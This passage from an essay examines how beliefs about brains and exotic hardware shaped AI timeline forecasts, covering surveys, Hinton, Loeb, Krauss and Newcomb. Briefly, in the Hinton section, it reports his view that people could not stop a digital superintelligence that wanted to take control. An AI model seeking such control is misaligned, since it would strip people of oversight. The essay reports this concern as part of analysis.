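This is only weak evidence that such beliefs had no effect, because the question was about what would contribute, not what was required. Someone who sees emulation as one of several routes has an extra reason to expect general AI soon, while someone who sees it as the only route has a reason to expect it late. Both would tick the same box, so their early and late dates could cancel out.

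The groups also differed in other ways. People who attend a conference on general AI mostly think it is achievable, whatever they expect it to run on. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made this objection in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), pointing out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers and that the general AI group, the largest, had also been the most willing to reply. The two conferences took place in Oxford, where Bostrom's institute had published its roadmap for emulation four years earlier, so the idea was probably fresh in many people's minds.

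The answers about approaches were not very consistent either. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven ticked "never" when asked by what year the aim would have a 50% chance of being achieved. The others must have skipped that question or given a date for something they had said no method would help bring about.

Some of the firmest sceptics are missing from the survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had argued since the 1960s that computers could not reproduce human skill, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the people who hadn't replied expected later dates, but three answers are too few to show much.

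Even a real ten-year difference between groups would be much smaller than the effect of how the question is worded. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters whose estimates went into Cotra's model gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. In a later survey, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be cheap and capable enough to fully replace human labour, or to transform the economy as much as full replacement would.

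Later surveys have mostly been about methods. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence polled 475 researchers, and 76% thought adding computing power and data to current approaches was unlikely to produce general AI, according to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*. Someone could agree with that and still expect a new method to succeed on the same GPUs.

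### Respondents who gave their reasons

Müller and Bostrom invited comments, and a few people explained how their view of computers had determined their dates. One comment in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* is from J. Mark Bishop, a British cognitive scientist. He could imagine machines matching people in narrow professions, such as flying military drones. But he thought combining such abilities would take a kind of understanding that he could not seriously envisage in a machine running an algorithm, and he cited Dreyfus and Searle. He wrote that this view "forces" the answer "never" for the date and zero for the chance of superintelligence.

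Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories, by contrast, thought that fairly simple algorithms already explained more than half of the brain regions involved in high-level thought, and that none of these algorithms needed "eccentric technology such as quantum computing". He therefore expected scientists to work out the rest by 2019 and high-level machine intelligence to arrive between 2017 and 2025. He was right that AI could advance without quantum computers, but it did so without the complete theory of the brain that he had expected to come first.

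C. D. Spyropoulos, a Greek AI researcher, doubted a machine based on digital technology could ever combine many different human abilities. He thought biological computers might do much better. He could not imagine how people would control them, and wrote, "It rather frightens me."

Bishop and Yamakawa both linked their dates to what they thought computers could do, as we would expect if such beliefs affect timelines. But people who add a comment to a questionnaire are more likely than most to have a worked-out argument. Spyropoulos's comment shows that someone can believe general AI needs exotic hardware and still be concerned about risk. Penrose also thought that devices "beyond" computers might one day be a worry.

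### Geoffrey Hinton and mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about digital hardware, his timeline and the danger of AI within a few months. Hinton, of the University of Toronto, developed many of the methods behind modern neural networks and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. According to Time (2023), he had always believed that the brain was better than the systems he was building, and that making them more like the brain would improve them. He never claimed, though, that general AI needed exotic hardware.

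For decades Geoffrey Hinton also thought success was far off. According to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023), he saw himself as part of a project that might succeed a century later, after his death. In a December 2024 interview (Nobel Prize, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*), he recalled assuming that superintelligence was so distant that worrying about it could wait.

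In late 2022 Hinton was still looking for something better than digital chips. In a paper that December, he proposed what he called mortal computation. No two analog circuits are quite alike, so a component meant to multiply a signal by 0.50 might multiply it by 0.48 on one chip and 0.53 on another. Digital engineers spend energy and money to remove such differences, so that the same program gives the same result on every machine. Hinton suggested that a chip that learns could instead adapt to its own irregularities. It could then run on very little power, and manufacturers wouldn't have to make it so precisely. *We will see a completely new type of computer* quotes him as saying there was "every reason for investigating this completely different type of computer".

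But such a chip's weights would work properly only on that chip, so everything it had learned would be lost when the hardware failed. That is why he called the computation mortal. A digital model is immortal by comparison, because anyone with a copy of its weights can run it on another machine.

Mortal chips are also hard to train. Backpropagation, the standard method, requires knowing exactly what every part of the network did, and nobody has that information for a chip whose quirks haven't been measured. Hinton's 2022 paper offered an alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, which trains each layer to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. It doesn't need a precise description of the hardware, but it was somewhat slower than backpropagation in his tests. In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) wrote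 that backpropagation scaled much better than any method yet found for analog hardware.

### What digital copies can share

The other advantage Hinton saw in digital computers is that identical copies of a model can pool what they learn. Suppose two copies start with one weight set to 0.500. Training on chemistry papers would raise the weight by 0.040 in the first copy, and training on court judgments would lower it by 0.010 in the second. Averaging the two changes and applying the result to both copies sets the weight to 0.515 in each. After this is done for every weight, each copy has learned from both sets of documents, although it was trained on only one.

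Averaging works because each weight does the same job in both copies. It wouldn't work for two brains, because no synapse in one corresponds exactly to a synapse in the other, and mortal chips would have the same problem. An old chip could pass on its knowledge only by producing outputs for a new one to imitate, which Hinton compared to education and called "a slow and painful process".

Geoffrey Hinton estimated in an interview that a sentence carries at most a few hundred bits of information, while copies of a model with a trillion weights share about a trillion bits each time they average their weights (quoted in the web notes *Geoffrey Hinton*). Someone who spoke a 300-bit sentence every five seconds would need more than 500 years to convey a trillion bits.

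The comparison exaggerates the advantage, because slightly adjusting a trillion weights doesn't add a trillion bits of knowledge. A thousand copies that pool what they learn from a thousand documents learn roughly what one copy would learn by reading them all. Pooling makes this much faster, but it doesn't help a model learn more from each document. That helps explain why language models know about so many subjects, but it doesn't show that they reason better than people. Dettmers had treated the same exchange of adjustments as an obstacle, but engineers have kept the delay it causes tolerable.

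### How Hinton's forecast changed

Hinton said in the same interview that he had been trying to design analog language models at Google, to save power, when he fully realised the advantages of being digital. "That got me scared," he said. According to Time, the change came in February 2023, when he had what he called a "slow eureka moment" and concluded that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and was "just not scaled up quite as big". In a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, he also said this idea had made him "really nervous" early that year.

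He left Google that spring. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would surpass human intelligence and now thought it was very close to doing so. He had once thought general AI might take a century. In May, according to Futurism's *Matter of Time*, he predicted it would take five to 20 years, though "without much confidence".

Hinton's concern about risk followed from his new forecast and from a separate argument about control. In the 2023 abstract, he wrote that people would be unlikely to stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control, so the most urgent research question was how to make sure that it never wanted to. He saw one advantage in such machines, which should be less prone to religion and war because they are immortal and did not evolve. In the Nobel interview, he said that the only good example he knew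 of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and that it had taken a lot of evolution to make that happen.

By his own account, a change of mind about hardware shortened his timeline and alarmed him, but other things happened at the same time. Fortune (2024), citing Wired, gives a different trigger, a chatbot correctly explaining why a joke he had made up was funny. The public had been using ChatGPT since November 2022. AI researchers in general, few of whom can have been working on analog chips, also brought their forecasts forward. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

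By 2023 the models could do much more, but the ability to copy weights was not new. Engineers had been averaging adjustments across many chips for years, and Hinton had worked at Google for a decade. Most likely, the models' performance made him doubt that brains were superior, and his analog research then gave him a reason for the doubt. Even so, the belief that brains were better seems to have helped keep his timeline long, because he gave up the long timeline when he gave up that belief.

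Hinton has mostly kept to the revised forecast. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI smarter than people at 50% within four to 19 years. A year earlier he had said five to 20, so the range still ran from about 2028 to 2043. He said he wished he had worried sooner. By October 2025, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* appeared, he had spent more than two years trying to persuade governments, companies and the public of the danger. He has since turned the example of the baby into a proposal, and in Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* he argues for building machines that care about people as a mother cares about her child.

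### Gerald Loeb and the receding brain

In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, Gerald Loeb (2015), a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, compared brains with chips and found no cause for alarm. He argued that rapid progress in science can reveal that a goal is further away than people thought, even as technology advances towards it. His example was space travel. As engineers moved from propeller planes to rockets, writers imagined people colonising the whole universe. Meanwhile, astronomers discovered that the universe contained billions of galaxies, so the goal grew more distant faster than rockets improved.

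He thought the same was happening with AI. Engineers would soon fit as many transistors on a piece of silicon as the brain has neurons. But neuroscientists had found that a single neuron processes information in a far more complex way than a transistor, and they kept finding more complexity. While futurologists counted transistors, he wrote, neuroscientists were "moving the goalposts of real intelligence". He argued that the singularity could be near only if discoveries about the nervous system were about to stop, and he advised readers not to bet on that.

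But discovering more galaxies did not make Mars harder to reach, and it made space travel look less adequate only to people who wanted to reach everything. Likewise, a discovery about neurons makes it harder to copy a brain in full, but no harder to write software or prove a theorem. Loeb's argument assumes that a machine must reproduce the brain's complexity to be as intelligent as a person, and he gave no separate reason to believe this.

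Despite his title, he also expected dense networks of "1950s style neurons" to be hugely disruptive and probably to make whole professions obsolete, even if engineers added nothing more biological. Today's language models are networks of roughly that kind. Müller and Bostrom had defined their high-level machine by its ability to do most human professions, so Loeb expected simple networks to partly meet the definition of a machine he thought nobody needed to fear. He set no date for real intelligence and allowed that something like it might eventually arrive, so later events have not strictly refuted his argument, though they have made it outdated.

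Loeb reasoned from features of neurons that chips lack, and Hinton from an ability of digital machines that brains lack, so each left out half of the evidence. Hinton's conclusion has held up better, mainly because he drew it after seeing what the models could do.

### Cause or rationalisation?

An argument about hardware can lead someone to expect general AI to arrive late, but someone who already thinks talk of AI takeover is silly may also look for such an argument. Loeb's essay could be read either way. He wrote of "paranoia" and of "nightmares of a gaggle of industrialists and philosophers who don't actually work in neuroscience", so he clearly disliked the idea of AI takeover, but he may have disliked it because of what he knew about neurons. Unimpressive AI systems may also have encouraged both the dismissal and the argument.

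One test of whether a belief led to a forecast is whether the forecast changes when the person gives up the belief. Hinton changed his forecast. Dettmers dropped his comparison with the brain but still concluded, for other reasons, that general AI would not happen. He might have done this if he had settled on the conclusion before finding reasons for it, but an honest researcher who found a better argument would do the same. Two cases are too few to show how common either pattern is.

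Some people also have financial reasons to play down the danger. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, one of the organisers of the 2009 poll, judged that most scepticism about superintelligence was honest debate. But he warned that companies might promote such doubts to avoid regulation, as other industries had done over tobacco and climate change.

Many people who dismissed the risk did so without an argument about hardware. When IEEE Spectrum asked technologists in 2017 whether human-level machines worried them, Carver Mead, the founder of neuromorphic engineering, said that people had always predicted disaster from new technology and had always been wrong. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wasn't worried because he thought such machines were more than a century away, and that the world would have changed beyond imagining by then. Searle argued in 2014 that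 a machine without consciousness could have no motives, however fast it ran, so his argument didn't depend on when such machines would arrive.

People who expect general AI soon aren't necessarily worried about it either. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* describes a 2011 poll of 60 people at another conference on general AI. Nearly half expected general AI before 2030, and about 85% thought it would benefit humanity. Most people at such conferences were trying to build it, so they had reason to view it favorably.

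Others expected an exotic route and still worried about the risks. Robin Hanson, who expected brain emulation to come first and to take up to a century, told IEEE Spectrum that anyone without qualms about such a large change wasn't paying attention. Bostrom co-wrote the emulation roadmap and then wrote *Superintelligence*, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI. In his survey with Müller, the group that most favored emulation also gave the highest probability of existential catastrophe.

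The 2011 Oxford poll has the most direct evidence that expected dates affect concern. People who gave a later year for a 10% chance of human-level AI were more likely to expect it to have neutral consequences, with a correlation of 0.8 (1 is a perfect match). But three-quarters of those years were 2030 or earlier, and the latest was 2080, so a few people with late dates could account for much of the result. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the philosophy group gave a median date only two years earlier than the most-cited authors did, yet its estimate of the chance of catastrophe was more than twice as high.

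Beliefs about hardware may also have affected which signs of progress people watched for. Sandberg and Bostrom asked the Oxford participants to name a milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. About a third of the answers mentioned emulating or uploading an animal's brain, such as a mouse's, a dog's or a monkey's. One respondent listed a quantum computer with 1,024 qubits, along with much cheaper ordinary computing and a machine as intelligent as a toddler. Nobody has yet emulated even a mouse's brain, so anyone waiting for that before taking general AI seriously would have had no warning of language models.

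## How an argument about mechanism becomes a forecast, and where it breaks

Many arguments for expecting general AI late, including Loeb's and Dettmers's, go through the same four steps:

1. The brain uses X.
2. Intelligence therefore needs X.
3. Engineers are far from building X.
4. General AI is therefore far off.

An argument that general AI needs exotic hardware makes claims about what the brain uses, what intelligence needs and what engineers can build. The supposed requirement may be a physical process, a kind of circuit or an amount of computing power. The person making the argument is often an expert in neuroscience or engineering, which cover the first and third claims. Nobody is an expert on the second, because it covers every possible way of building an intelligent machine.

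The physicist Lawrence Krauss took all four steps in a few sentences of *What, Me Worry?* (2015), an essay explaining why he did not share most concerns about AI. He estimated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, roughly what all of humanity uses. The brain draws about 10 watts, a trillion times less. The efficiency of computers was doubling about every three years, so a trillionfold gain would take 40 doublings, or 120 years.

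Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap for brain emulation, checked the numbers in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016). He calculated that 10 terawatts would let average computers of the time perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second, more than most estimates of what a brain does. He also cited a median estimate of 10^18. A good graphics card used 0.04 billionths of a joule per operation, so 10^18 operations a second would take 40 megawatts. The table shows how Krauss's forecast changes if the machine can draw 100 megawatts, about the least that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs.

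| Assumptions | Power needed in 2015 | Power allowed | Doublings | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss's own | 10 terawatts | 10 watts | 40 | 120 years |
| Same, but with a larger power supply | 10 terawatts | 100 megawatts | 17 | 50 years |
| Larger supply, 10^18 operations a second, graphics cards | 40 megawatts | 100 megawatts | 0 | None |

Krauss required a machine to run on as little power as a brain but gave no reason for this, and a data centre doesn't have to meet that requirement. Dropping it shortens the forecast by 70 years.

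### Where each argument broke

| Author | X | What went wrong | What still stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | Non-computable physics | Nobody has shown that the brain uses it, and digital machines have helped to prove deep theorems | It may still explain human understanding |
| Searle | The brain's causal powers | He inferred that machines without consciousness could not be dangerous | Programs may not be enough for consciousness |
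| Versace and Chandler | Memory beside the processor, on little power | AI advanced on GPUs, and their own hardware missed its five-year date | Such chips can save energy |
| Allen | A scientific understanding of thought | AI companies built capable systems without one | Neuroscientists still lack one |
| Hanson | A detailed copy of a brain | He expected it to come first, but AI sped up | A human copy is still far off |
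| Dettmers (2015) | 10^21 FLOP/s | He overcounted the brain's operations, and AI does much of the same work with far fewer | Supercomputers improved about as slowly as he expected |
| Loeb | The complexity of real neurons | He gave no reason why performance should depend on it | Neurons are as complex as he wrote |
| Krauss | The brain's energy efficiency | AI companies bought more electricity | Nobody has matched the brain's range of abilities on its power budget |

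Most of these arguments went wrong in generalizing from brains to all intelligence. The estimates of how hard the exotic hardware would be to build were more accurate, except that Versace and Chandler thought theirs was nearly ready and expected AI to follow soon.

Penrose, unlike the others, first argued that a particular mechanism was necessary and then looked for it in the brain. Few logicians accept his argument, but Loeb and Krauss gave no argument for necessity. Searle claimed that a mechanism was necessary for understanding, not for performance, and Hanson only made a bet about which technology would be ready first.

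### What one working example can show

The brain shows that its combination of properties is enough for intelligence, but not which of them, such as being warm, wet or made of cells, are needed. To find out, one would have to remove properties one at a time or find a second intelligent thing that lacks some of them. For most of the period nobody had a second example. Language models now provide one for the tasks they can do, so any property they lack is unnecessary for those tasks, even if brains depend on it.

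In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain would be just as intelligent, evolution would still have produced the complicated brain people have, because a brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. We would therefore see the same brain whether or not a simple design would work.

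Kokotajlo also says that such an argument can be repaired by showing that AI probably needs X, and that X will stay out of reach even when engineers have much more computing power. His example is learning from little data. People need far less data to learn than AI does, and work such as running a company provides little of it. If larger networks hardly improve at this and decades of research have not solved it, AI that transforms the world may be a long way off. Kokotajlo suspected that some of these premises were false but called the argument a good one, and it is better than an appeal to the complexity of neurons.

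The computing power needed to simulate a brain is also a poor guide to how much intelligence requires. The work needed for one machine to imitate another depends mostly on how different the two are. Sandberg points out that a computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. A computer that sorted the list by simulating the person's neurons would do an enormous amount of unnecessary work. Imitation is just as wasteful when a person does a large language model's arithmetic by hand, which would take thousands of years to produce one fragment of text, even though people can write sentences in seconds.

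The brain also evolved under limits that engineers can escape. According to figures Sandberg cites, if its neurons fired more than about three times a second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, so no more than about 1% of them can fire at once. Sparse firing may therefore be partly a way to keep power use down to 20 watts, though neuromorphic engineers often treat it as a lesson about how to compute. The brain also relies for cooling on blood that is already at body temperature. Learning time is limited too, because an animal that spent ten times as long learning would be exposed to predators for ten times as long before it could reproduce. A company, by contrast, can train a model on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

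Discoveries about neurons can postpone a forecast indefinitely if every new detail counts as a requirement. If neuroscientists raised their estimate of the brain's computation as fast as computing got cheaper, the forecast date would always stay the same number of years away, even though nobody had shown that the new details mattered. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the emulation roadmap's estimates of the memory needed to emulate a human brain range from 5 × 10^15 bits to more than 10^28, depending on the level of detail.

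Researchers can test whether a detail matters by leaving it out of a model and seeing what the model can no longer do. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the currents through a neuron's membrane, take about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. Eugene Izhikevich's model takes 13, and Sandberg suggests that this simpler model may be enough to get the right behaviour. If so, most of the arithmetic in the detailed model isn't needed for that behaviour. But researchers would also have to test learning, which may depend on chemistry that both models omit.

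### How much the requirement matters to the date

Let R be the claim that general AI requires X, and A its arrival by a certain date. The chance of A is then

P(A) = P(A | R) × P(R) + P(A | not R) × P(not R)

where P(A | R) means the chance of A if R is true. Suppose general AI has a 2% chance of arriving by the date if it requires X, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Someone who is 90% confident in the requirement should give a forecast of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%.

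| Confidence that AI requires X | Chance of AI by the date | Share of that chance that comes from the requirement being false |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0% |
| 99% | 2.4% | 17% |
| 90% | 5.8% | 69% |
| 75% | 11.5% | 87% |
| 50% | 21% | 95% |

With 90% confidence that X is required, more than two-thirds of the forecast comes from the possibility that it isn't. Proving that X is impossible to build would lower the forecast only from 5.8% to 4%, while reducing confidence in the requirement to 50% would raise it to 21%. Yet writers such as Dettmers and Loeb spent most of their effort on what the brain does and how far engineers are from reproducing it.

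*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines scientific reports that call a catastrophe extremely unlikely. If a report puts the chance at one in a billion, that figure holds only if its argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million. A proof of impossibility has the same weakness. The paper cites a check of articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. An argument about what every possible intelligence requires is much harder to check than a statistic.

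Confidence also drops when an argument has several parts. Penrose's argument works only if Gödel's theorem shows that people are not programs, physics contains a non-computable process, the brain uses that process, and programs cannot get the same results another way. Someone who gives each of these an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should be only 41% confident in the requirement. With the same 2% and 40%, the forecast is 24%. Independent arguments for the requirement can raise confidence again, as Ord and colleagues point out about arguments in general.

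The 40% chance of AI if X isn't required also needs defending. Someone who thinks the software is decades away regardless of hardware might put it at 5%. The forecast is then 2.3% with 90% confidence that AI requires X and 3.5% with 50% confidence, so the hardware question hardly changes it.

People may not base their forecasts on arguments about mechanism. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, found that when he seemed to change someone's mind about part of their reasoning, their overall estimate rarely changed. He suspected that the parts they discussed had never determined the date they gave, and thought the same might be true of his own forecasts.

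### Forecasting a capability or a solution

Muehlhauser thought it was probably easier to forecast what technology will be able to do than how it will do it, because people have stronger incentives to achieve a capability than to achieve it in a particular way. For example, one can predict how much computing a dollar will buy in twenty years more confidently than what type of computer will provide it. Companies pay for software that can write programs, and few care whether it runs on spiking neurons or matrix multiplication. A forecast that depends on one type of hardware fails if another type achieves the capability first.

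AI capabilities are still hard to forecast. Muehlhauser's 70% range for when machines could do nearly all jobs ran from about 10 to 120 years away. He gave little weight to forecasts based on the brain's computing power, partly because better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, developed ways to test such claims by identifying the future events they rule out and the assumptions they leave unstated. They found that John Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem relies on a hidden assumption that a real program behaves like an ideal formal system, in which every consequence of the axioms is available at once. Neither real programs nor people can derive all those consequences at once. The paper also extracts a weaker, testable prediction that self-reference would cause problems for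 advanced AI. Self-reference has not been an obvious obstacle for language models.

"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" (2014) draws a prediction from Searle's Chinese Room, though Searle had placed no limit on what machines could do. Suppose two teams try to build a machine that passes the Turing test, one with ordinary programs and the other with brain-like parts. If only brain-like parts can produce understanding, and understanding is hard to fake, the team using them should be more likely to succeed. In 2014 it was too early to tell. Programs on ordinary chips have since won, but the prediction assumed that the teams were otherwise equal, and the companies using GPUs had far more money. The result is therefore weak evidence against the intuition behind Searle's argument, and no evidence against the argument itself.

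One review of AI predictions rated Hubert Dreyfus's better than most. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and explained why programs would struggle with ambiguous language and context. But he also thought that computers might be near the limit of their abilities and that people would have to consider "non-digital automata" in the long run. Different programs on digital machines later overcame many of the problems he had correctly identified in the programs of 1965, so he was wrong to blame the type of machine.

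Armstrong and colleagues warn against judging old predictions by what happened later. In 1965 a reader had good reason to trust the computer scientists who organised the Dartmouth workshop over Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, even though he turned out to be more accurate about the next few decades. The one consistent pattern they found was that all the predictors were overconfident.

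They also distinguish "grind", where steady work will reach the goal, from "insight", which requires a new idea. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but not when an insight will come. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, still unsolved in 2014, and they asked how anyone could predict when that would change. Alpöge found a proof 12 years later by working with Claude. A claim that X is far off is unreliable if X needs a new idea, because the idea could come next year or never.

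### Simon Newcomb and the flying machine

Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer of his time, argued about flight in much the same way. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he concluded that a machine able to carry even one person through the air would need "some new metal or some new force". The Wright brothers flew a little over two years later.

Newcomb's main argument was about size. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight increases eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to support twice as much. He inferred that small machines would fly best, and that the first successful one would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect. In an essay in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906), he added that a bird has a brain, nerves and muscles, while a machine would need "crude and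 clumsy" substitutes such as steam engines, and would have to carry a heavy person to steer it. He thought the case against flight with known materials and forces was as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact could be.

The law about size is correct, but it applies only to machines of the same design. Newcomb conceded this when Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that an inventor could change the design instead of enlarging it. The Wrights used large, light wings made of cloth and wood, and a petrol engine that drove propellers. After Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American recalled Newcomb's prediction and said that Atwood's machine had needed no new forces or materials.

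Mechanism still mattered, because aircraft needed engines that were powerful enough for their weight. Kokotajlo and his research assistant collected data on pre-1910 engines and found that their power-to-weight ratio reached that of bird muscle around the time of the first flights. He thinks this determined the decade in which people learned to fly, and that insight and experiment determined who did it first. Engineers had to match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, but could ignore flapping, feathers and energy efficiency.

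The comparison between flight and AI has limits. Everyone could see whether an aeroplane had left the ground, and engineers could calculate the power and lift it needed. People still disagree about whether general AI exists, and nobody can calculate how much computing intelligence needs. Flight is also only one case, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence about AI. Newcomb warned that past wonders do not show that everything is possible. His example was a government expedition to Texas that tried to make rain by setting off dynamite, against the advice of scientists who thought the idea absurd.

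### Limits that did bind

Some forecasts based on physical limits succeed. In February 2001, Intel's architecture chief, Pat Gelsinger, told a conference of chip designers that the usual way of making processors faster was reaching a power limit. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), he expected the number of transistors on a chip to keep growing for another decade, but thought the industry would have to find other ways to use them. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported his warning that chips would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade if their design didn't change.

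The power a processor uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so power rises roughly with the cube of the speed. For years engineers controlled this by making transistors smaller and lowering the voltage, but transistors leak too much current if the voltage drops too far. *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World* (Naffziger, 2006), a presentation by a senior engineer at AMD, showed that clock speeds had levelled off and listed power limits as a reason. The fastest desktop processors went from about 300 megahertz in 1997 to nearly 4 gigahertz in 2004, but two decades later they had reached only about 6 gigahertz.

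One of Gelsinger's remedies was to put several processors on one chip. Under the cube rule, two processors at 79% of full speed together use about as much power as one at full speed, since 2 × 0.79³ is about 0.99. If the work divides evenly, they do 1.58 times as much. GPUs take this much further, with thousands of small units at moderate speeds, which suits neural networks well. The limit was real, and the industry responded by moving towards the kind of chip that AI later used.

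Gelsinger predicted the end of one design and suggested what might replace it, whereas Dettmers predicted in 2020 that AI models would soon stop improving much. A limit on one method can support a forecast about that method, but a forecast about a capability requires a limit on every method of achieving it, just as conservation of energy rules out every design for a perpetual-motion machine.

Claims that progress requires a particular technology are occasionally right. Hot Chips' *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, slides from a chip conference talk, quotes an old prediction that only CMOS would let manufacturers take full advantage of denser chips, because the alternatives used too much power. CMOS, which pairs transistors so that they draw very little current except when they switch, did become the standard technology, and GPUs use it. The prediction compared CMOS with specific rivals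 whose power use engineers could measure, but nobody can compare all possible designs of an intelligent machine this way.

### Which predictions people remember

Collections of failed predictions circulate more widely than lists of correct ones because they are entertaining, so sceptics look worse than they were. People remember Newcomb's prediction about flight because the Wrights proved him wrong so soon. Far fewer remember who correctly predicted that clock speeds would stop rising.

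Enthusiasts can suffer from the same effect. After reading many early AI forecasts in context, Muehlhauser concluded that people commonly exaggerate how much hype there was in the 1950s and 1960s. He also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one widely used collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

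Counting only settled claims also makes claims of impossibility look less reliable than they are. Suppose ten people each name a different thing they say digital computers can never do, and six of them are right. Computers eventually do the other four things, while the six correct claims remain open. The count then shows four failures and no successes, and a reader may conclude that such claims are always wrong.

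A fairer count would use claims with a date or a number, since events can confirm them as well as refute them. It would also include unmemorable forecasts, collected before anyone knew how they turned out. Gelsinger's warning would count as a success, and so would much of what Dettmers predicted about supercomputer speeds.
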